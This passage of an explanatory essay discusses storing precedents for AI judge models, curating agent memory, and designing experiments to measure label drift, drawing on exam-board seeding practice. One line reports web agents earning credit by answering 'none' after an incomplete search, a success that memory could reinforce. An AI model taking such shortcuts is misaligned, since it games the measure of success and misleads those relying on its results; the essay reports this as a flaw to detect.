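In their experiment, Xiong and colleagues got the best results by storing only correct outputs. They call this human review, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each output with the known answer. A borderline case such as the father's may have no such answer. A language model can check the outputs instead, but its mistakes then affect which ones are stored. Checking by a model nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy compared with storing nothing new, but lowered the driving agent's.

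Deleting bad records later has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and had usually done badly on those tasks. When they judged performance against known answers, the deletions raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged performance, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because the model's mistakes caused good records to be deleted. A developer who wants to delete precedents this way first needs a reliable check on whether the new labels are right.

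Removing records just because the agent seldom retrieved them was safer. When researchers used known answers to decide what to store, this removal cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Chen and Zhang's similar suggestion, to retire precedents that judges rarely cite, may therefore keep a case store small with little loss of accuracy, but it won't remove wrong decisions that judges cite often.

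Another option is to revise entries as new evidence arrives. Song and colleagues compared several attempts at the same task, drew a lesson from them, and checked it against related entries. If two lessons conflicted, the system wrote a new one that stated when each applied and deleted the old ones. This method succeeded on 72.9% of a set of web tasks, compared with 70.1% when the system only added entries and 64.2% without memory. When the system could also rewrite entries repeatedly, success fell to 54.6%. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 43.2% accuracy with repeated rewriting, compared with 50.0% when the agent only added lessons and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. For a case store, these results favour keeping the original facts beside each decision, so that a person can reconsider it without relying on a model's summary.

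Song and colleagues' system also looked for successes with bad reasoning. On the web tasks, an agent could get credit for answering "none" after an incomplete search, and a memory of that success would teach it to give up early. Counting only success and failure lowered results by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website. A precedent can also be right for a bad reason. Someone might correctly label the flatmate case "violates" solely because the camera was in a kitchen. Checking the label wouldn't reveal the bad reason, and a stored explanation could carry it over to the father's case.

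It also helps to know where a lesson came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent could reliably solve without memory. When the agent failed these tasks with memory, 52% of the failures could be traced to an entry it had followed, usually a wrong one. The paper's method, which links entries to the evidence for them, reduced the rate at which memory made the agent fail from 6.5% to 4.5%.

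However, deleting a wrong entry may not undo its effects. Wang and colleagues point out that the records of tasks an agent completed under a bad lesson stay in memory, and the agent can draw the same lesson from them again. They found that lessons associated with lower success were more common among those drawn from such records, by up to 55 percentage points in one setting. Harder tasks could explain this association, and the researchers don't claim it is causal.

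When someone overturns a wrong decision in a case store, the later cases that judges labeled after seeing it may still be on file as precedents. A developer who saves the list of precedents shown with each label can find those cases and have them judged again.

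## How to test for shared meaning rather than copied rulings

If precedents make labels steadier, a developer still has to find out whether the judges share a reading of the principle or only repeat the same rulings. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that can distinguish the two, so the design that follows is a proposal. Most of its conditions and safeguards come from Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, and its method of measuring drift comes from organisations that mark essays. It also gives different judges different case stores, which nobody seems to have tried with labels.

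One part of the design follows the same cases for months to see whether precedents reduce drift. A quicker part changes the precedents or the principle and checks how this affects the labels, which shows what a judge takes from a precedent.

### How exam boards monitor drift

In essay scoring, many people apply one written guide, and a score should mean the same next year as it does now. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes rater drift as changes in how raters interpret and use the scoring criteria. This is label drift with human judges, except that a testing organisation can observe only the scores and has to infer how raters interpreted the criteria.

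British exam boards check examiners with "seeds". According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a guide on the UK government's website, senior examiners choose some student answers before marking starts and agree on a mark for each. The board then mixes these answers at random into the examiners' ordinary work. Examiners don't know which answers are seeds, and one who gives a seed a mark far from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, gives a typical seeding rate of about 5%.

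The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests school pupils across the United States, also compares scorers between years. *NAEP Scoring*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), explains that current scorers re-score answers that other people scored in an earlier assessment. A second scorer also re-scores 5% or 25% of the current answers, depending on the size of the sample, which shows how much scorers disagree within a single year. For items worth two or three points, NCES expects agreement between years to be within 8 percent of the agreement among scorers in the earlier year. For items worth four to six points, it expects agreement to be within 10 percent.

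Seeds show whether an examiner is right by the senior examiners' standard, and re-marked answers show whether scores have changed. A test of precedents needs to measure both, because a changed label may be a new error or the correction of an old one.

Where programmes monitor their scorers, drift can be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, summarises a study that used expert-scored answers to measure how strict scorers were. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The company puts the cumulative effect on students' scores at less than one scaled score point. This gives little reassurance to a developer who replaces the judge model, because every label then comes from a new judge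 at once.

Essay scorers also work with something like precedents. NCES says that for each NAEP item, staff print 200 sample answers and choose some as "anchor papers" and practice sets. NAEP's monitoring can't show whether these examples reduce drift, because it doesn't compare scorers who trained on them with scorers who didn't.

### Audit cases and a parallel arm

For AI feedback, the developer would record the labels of a set of *audit cases* at the start and put the same cases back into the judge's work later. Drift is the share of audit cases whose later label differs from the original. Repeating this every month, and just before and after each change of model version, would help separate gradual drift from a sudden shift.

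In a second arm of the experiment, the same models label the same cases on the same dates, using the same principle text but no precedents. The effect of precedents is the drift with them minus the drift without them. If drift falls from one quarter to the next in both arms, something other than precedents caused it.

Re-inserting audit cases is easier with a language model in one respect, because a model that receives each case in a fresh call can't remember seeing it before. But the search might retrieve the case's own earlier record, and the judge could copy the old label. Measured drift would then be zero only because of the copying. The developer therefore has to keep the audit cases, and near-copies of them, out of the case store.

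Suppose there are 200 audit cases with two possible labels, and 20 of the labels are wrong at the start. After six months, the results are these:

| | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 10 | 2 |
| Right labels that became wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Labels that changed | 30 | 12 |
| Drift | 15% | 6% |
| Wrong at the end | 30 | 28 |

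Two sums give the last rows:

drift = (corrections + new errors) / number of cases

wrong at the end = wrong at the start − corrections + new errors

Precedents cut drift by 9 percentage points, which is more than half, but left the number of errors almost the same. Of the 18 label changes they prevented, 10 would have introduced errors and 8 would have corrected them. The judge corrected half of its original errors without precedents, but only a tenth with them. A developer who looked only at drift would therefore overestimate how much precedents helped.

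Neither arm did as well as the original labels, of which only 20 were wrong. Keeping the old labels would have been the best policy for these cases, but it wouldn't provide labels for new cases. If 60 of the original labels had been wrong, the loss of corrections would have mattered much more.

In the example, both arms happen to start with the same number of errors. In a real test, each arm needs its own starting labels. If the arm with precedents started from labels made without them, the effect of introducing precedents would count as drift. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, correct precedents made DeepSeek stricter immediately.

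Some of the changes would be noise, so each arm labels the audit cases twice on the first day to measure it. Suppose the repeat changes 16 labels without precedents and 8 with them. Subtracting these from the six-month changes leaves 14 without precedents and 4 with them. Of the 9-point reduction, 4 points come from a less noisy judge and 5 from less change over time. Both are useful, but only the second helps when the judge model changes.

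### How the choice of audit cases can create false drift

Violations are often rare, so a developer may want to add extra ones to the audit set. Doing so can make an unchanged judge look more lenient. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, worked out what happens when scoring stays the same and only the mix of re-scored answers varies.

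Suppose a judge labels 80% of ordinary cases "complies" and 20% "violates". When it labels a case again, it repeats a "complies" label 90% of the time and a "violates" label 60% of the time. These are the results for four audit sets, with the judge unchanged throughout:

| Audit cases first labelled "complies" | Labels that stay the same | Kappa | Share labelled "violates", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
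| 80% (the ordinary mix) | 84% | 0.50 | 20%, then 20% |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 | 10%, then 15% |
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 | 30%, then 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 50%, then 35% |

McClellan and colleagues give the figures behind the top three rows, using scores of 1 and 0, and the bottom row applies the same probabilities to an evenly split set. In that row, the judge seems to have become much more lenient, and agreement is 9 points below its ordinary level, which would miss NCES's 8-percent tolerance for simple items, even though the judge has not changed.

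The cause is regression to the mean. Some cases are labeled "violates" by chance and get "complies" on the next try. In the ordinary mix, an equal number of cases change the other way. An audit set with extra "violates" labels has more cases that can change to "complies" and fewer that can change to "violates".

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested a method for detecting drift in a large simulation. They grouped answers by the first score each received, compared later scores with an immediate second scoring within each group, and then combined the results. This method gave false alarms only about 2% of the time, whatever the mix of scores in the re-scored set. An ordinary paired t-test gave far too many when the set held equal numbers of each score. The data came from statistical models of scoring, so real judges could behave less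 regularly. Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same issue arises when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new one is an improved version of the old.

With two labels, the calculation is short. On the first day, an immediate repeat labels 10% of the "complies" cases and 60% of the "violates" cases as "violates". Six months later, the figures are 16% and 70%. Weighting the changes by the ordinary mix gives

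0.8 × (16 − 10) + 0.2 × (70 − 60) = 6.8

The judge has become stricter by 6.8 percentage points, and this figure doesn't depend on how many violations the developer put in the audit set. The developer should report it beside the share of changed labels, which doesn't show whether the judge became stricter or more lenient. The correction is still needed with a parallel arm because, even though both arms use the same audit cases, regression to the mean will be smaller in one arm than in the other if precedents reduce noise.

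### What each explanation predicts

The quick part of the test compares two simple accounts of how precedents affect the judge. They may show the judge what the principle means, or the judge may repeat the decisions recorded in the ones it sees.

| What the judge receives | Shared meaning predicts | Copying predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Principle text only | Judges split on borderline cases | Judges split on borderline cases |
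| Text and an empty lookup, in which the search returns no cases | Same as text only | Same as text only |
| Facts of past cases without decisions | Labels may move if the facts draw attention to a distinction in the text | Same as the empty lookup |
| Correct decisions | More agreement and fewer errors | More agreement and fewer errors |
| Reversed decisions on clear precedents | Little effect, because the text contradicts the decisions | Labels follow the reversed decisions |
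| Other cases on the same point, instead of close variants | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears |
| Amended text with old precedents | Labels change where the amendment requires it | Labels stay with the old decisions |
| Split stores that lean opposite ways | Agreement stays above text only | Agreement falls below text only |

The accounts predict the same result when the stored decisions are correct, and a developer would normally use correct ones. So a successful trial with a good case store can't show which account is right.

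The empty lookup tests whether searching affects the judge even when it returns no cases. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek approved 53.6% of requests after an empty lookup and 55.6% with no lookup, a difference that could easily be noise. Another model might react differently, so the condition is worth keeping.

Yao and colleagues found that, with facts alone, approvable precedents made approval less likely, which neither account predicts. If all the judges become stricter after seeing good cases, they may agree more without copying anything or learning what the principle means. The developer can detect this by reporting the share of each label in every condition, alongside agreement.

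Reversing the precedents' decisions is informative only if the principle's text already settles those cases. In the invented camera example, nobody told the flatmate about the kitchen camera, so marking that case "complies" contradicts the principle, and a judge that reads the principle should be less likely to follow that label. But the text doesn't settle the case of a grandmother who was told about a motion sensor and has forgotten. Changing that decision from "complies" to "violates" implies that being told isn't enough. A judge that learns meaning from precedents should then change its label for the father with dementia, just as a copying judge would, so the reversal can't distinguish between them.

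The comparison between close variants and other cases also needs care, because when Yao and colleagues replaced a request's own variants with another request's, they often changed the relevant rule as well as the wording. A better replacement would raise the same question in a different setting. For the father's case, it could be a client who agreed in January that her running coach could follow her location and has since forgotten. This case doesn't contain the words "camera" and "kitchen", but it still depends on whether someone who has forgotten has "knowledge". If a judge learns from the grandmother's case but not from the runner's, it is probably responding to surface resemblance.

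### Split stores

Judges who share a case store can agree just by copying the same rulings, as the kappa calculations for copied majorities showed. Separate stores prevent this only if a judge who copied from one would reach different labels than a judge who copied from the other. Two stores of similar, correctly decided cases would still give both judges the same ruling to copy.

For the father's case, the developer could write two stores that apply one reading, under which telling someone is enough. Store A contains:

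- The grandmother case: she was told about the motion sensor and has forgotten. Recorded decision: complies.
- The nanny case: the parents told her about the camera in the playroom. Recorded decision: complies.
- The tenant case: the landlord told him about the camera on the stairs. Recorded decision: complies.

Store B contains:

- The flatmate case: nobody told him about the camera in the kitchen. Recorded decision: violates.
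- The lodger case: nobody told her about the microphone in the kitchen. Recorded decision: violates.
- The patient case: a nurse told him about the camera on the ward, and he slept while it recorded him. Recorded decision: complies.

A judge that copies the majority labels the father's case "complies" when given store A and "violates" when given store B. A judge that works out what the cases mean by "knowledge" can reach "complies" with either store, because the grandmother's case and the patient's case both show that a person can have "knowledge" without being aware at the time.

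Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Working alone, each judge labels the father's case "complies" 60% of the time. A copying judge repeats the majority decision of its store half the time and otherwise decides alone. A judge that learns the meaning finds the reading half the time and otherwise decides alone. The table gives the probability that two such judges agree:

| | Text only | Both use store A | Both use store B | One uses each store |
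|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 52% | 68% | 58% | 38% |
| Shared meaning | 52% | 68% | 68% | 68% |

With store A, the two kinds of judge look identical. When two copying judges use different stores, they agree less than they would with no precedents. When both use store B, they agree more, but mostly on the label that conflicts with the store's own reading.

Half of the new cases should have "violates" as the right label under the stores' reading. Otherwise two judges could agree only because precedents made both more lenient. The first run should use the same model for both judges, so that any disagreement comes from the stores or from noise. A later run could pair an old model version with a new one.

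Giving judges separate case stores also simulates how a single store changes as it grows. If judges agree less when their stores differ, labels will probably drift as new precedents arrive, even if every decision follows the same reading.

In a stricter version, one model reads a store of past cases and writes down the rule it finds there, and the judge receives that rule but none of the cases. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) did something similar for search results in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read up to 16 passages that people had graded for relevance and write programs to grade the rest. They told it to find general rules that explained the grades, without referring to the passages by their wording. On four of the seven test collections, the programs agreed with the human assessors more than language models with the graded passages in their prompts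 did. Relevance to a search query is a much simpler idea than "knowledge", but the result suggests that a model can sometimes draw a rule from graded examples. If the rules drawn from stores A and B produced the same labels, that would be good evidence of a shared reading.

### Amended text with old precedents

Experiments that change a policy usually show the judge no past cases, so they can't reveal whether precedents make the judge less responsive to the policy text. The proposed test changes the text both with and without old precedents in the prompt.

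Suppose the principle's wording changes from "without that person's knowledge" to "without that person's consent". In a new case, a sixteen-year-old knows that her parents track her phone and has told them to stop, and the response explains how to continue. The response complies with the old text because she knows about the tracking, but it violates the new text because she objects. The search returns the earlier case of the nine-year-old, recorded as "complies" because the child knew about the tracking. A judge that applies the new text should set that precedent aside, because nobody asked whether the child agreed.

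The test needs cases whose answer the amendment should change and cases whose answer it shouldn't. Suppose there are 50 of each. Given only the amended principle, the judge changes 40 of the labels that should change. When it is also given old precedents, it changes 15, so the precedents prevented 25 correct changes. Changes among the other 50 cases would show how many labels change for no good reason.

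Each precedent should include the version of the text it was decided under. Otherwise, a judge might reasonably take the child case as evidence of what "consent" means in the new principle. A developer whose system doesn't record the version could also run the test without it to see what would happen in practice.

### Where the reference answers come from

To count corrections and errors, the developer needs right answers that don't depend on the case store. Exam boards take theirs from senior examiners, whose mark for a seed they call "definitive", according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update*. That suits exam boards because their examiners are supposed to mark as the senior examiners would. But if the people who decided the precedents also set the reference answers, a judge could get a high score by imitating their habits, as in Chen and Zhang's experiments.

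The three annotators in Yao and colleagues' experiment judged 40 requests using only the written policy, without seeing the recorded decisions or the experimental conditions. Each annotator first answered independently, with "insufficient information" as an option, and the group then agreed on a final answer. The final answer was "insufficient information" for one request.

That option is especially important when a principle is vague. If careful readers can't tell from the text whether the father has "knowledge", neither label is an error. Such cases should count toward drift and agreement but not toward errors. They are also the best cases for split stores, which are used to test whether judges reach the reading that their precedents support. The developer should report those results as agreement with the reading each store's precedents support, not as accuracy.

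An amended principle needs new reference answers. Different people should set them, because the original annotators may remember their answers under the old text.

### Choosing borderline cases

Precedents can help most on borderline cases, so the test should include many such cases. A common mistake would be to use the same labels both to choose these cases and to measure how the judge behaves without precedents.

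Suppose a judge approves a certain kind of case 90% of the time. If the developer asks four times and keeps every case with a mixed result, about 34% of these cases will look borderline:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 0.34

In the calls used to select these cases, the judge approved them only 71% of the time on average. In fresh calls it will approve them 90% of the time again. If the developer used the first calls as the baseline and added useless precedents to the fresh ones, the precedents would seem to raise approval by 19 percentage points.

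Yao and colleagues avoided this by using four calls to choose requests and new calls to measure the baseline. But the selection was still specific to the model that made the first four calls, and most of the requests were not borderline for GPT-5.6 Luna. This matters for drift because a case that is borderline for the current judge may be easy for its successor, or vice versa. The audit set should therefore combine borderline cases with a random sample of ordinary ones. The random sample would also show whether precedents damage labels that were already stable.

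### Counting cases and principles

If a language model labels the same case a thousand times, the developer still has only one case. Kapetanovic and colleagues had many scores for each of their 20 texts, so they calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the texts instead of treating each score as independent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the interval for the effect of a prior score ran from −1.14 to −0.25 points. Treating its 8,000 scores per condition as independent would have given an interval only about 0.1 points wide and hidden how much the effect varied between texts.

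Cases under the same principle can also be alike. If 150 of 200 cases concern surveillance, a peculiarity of the surveillance principle could determine the result. Yao and colleagues checked for this with a test that averages the effect within each principle. The test then reverses the signs of these averages in every combination and counts how many combinations give an overall effect at least as large as the observed one.

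The choice of unit changed one result. When the precedents were variants of another request, the recorded-decision effect had a p-value of 0.003 if requests were treated as independent and 0.055 if policies were. A developer who wants to know whether precedents help with principles in general should rely on the test that treats policies as independent.

This also sets a minimum for the number of principles. With *P* principles, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᴾ. Five principles can't give less than 0.0625, however many cases there are, while six can reach 0.031. The test would be more convincing with 20 or more, which a constitution with dozens of clauses can supply. If people do the labelling, the analysis should resample annotators as well.

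An experiment large enough to detect a reduction in drift may be too small to show that precedents did not increase errors. In the example with 200 audit cases, drift fell by 9 points, which is a clear effect even under the least favourable statistical assumption, that no case changed in both arms. The difference in errors is much less certain. Depending on which cases were wrong in each arm, the interval could run from about 7 points fewer errors with precedents to 5 points more. Ten times as many cases would narrow it to about two points either side.

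### Deciding in advance what would count

With eight conditions and several measures, at least one result will probably look significant by chance. Twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Yao and colleagues reduced this risk by grouping related tests and applying Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

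They also fixed each experiment's measures, tests and success criteria before making the main model calls. An effect met the criteria only if it was in the predicted direction, its interval excluded zero and its p-value was below 0.05. Some experiments also required a minimum effect size, such as 8 percentage points. They reported any other analysis as additional, so a reader can give it less weight.

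The same discipline applies to prompts, because a developer could keep rewording the instructions about precedents until drift on the audit cases fell. Agichtein and colleagues developed their prompts on two collections of search results, tried them on a third, and froze them before running the method on four more. The equivalent here is to develop the prompt on some principles and test it on others.

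For the proposed experiment, reasonable criteria might be these. The thresholds are suggestions, and a developer could defend others.

- Precedents reduce drift if it is at least 5 points lower than in the parallel arm, after subtracting first-day noise, and the interval excludes zero.
- They do so without harm if the interval for the difference in errors rules out an increase of more than 2 points.
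- The judges share a reading if agreement with opposite-leaning split stores is higher than with the text alone, and the judges make at least four fifths as many of the required changes after an amendment with old precedents as they do without them.
- The judges copy if agreement with split stores is lower than with the text alone, and reversed decisions on clear precedents move the labels toward the reversal.

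Some results would meet neither of the last two criteria. A judge might copy the rulings from near-duplicates and interpret everything else, or follow precedents until the text changes and then ignore them. The developer should then report each condition separately, because a single score would hide which kind of precedent caused the problem.

The developer should also decide what to do if the audit finds drift. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists the usual responses to a human scorer who fails on seeded answers: more training, re-scoring the person's work, or dismissal. A developer can return to the previous model version and have a trusted judge relabel everything since the last clean audit. With monthly audits, the judge would have to redo at most a month of labels, provided no model has been trained on them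 in the meantime.

The quick part takes little compute. In one run, Yao and colleagues tested 14 combinations of precedents on 65 requests, six times each, or 5,460 short decisions. The slow part needs only two arms, but it has to run through at least one change of model version, and the developer has to keep the store, the search and the prompt fixed or record the date of any change.
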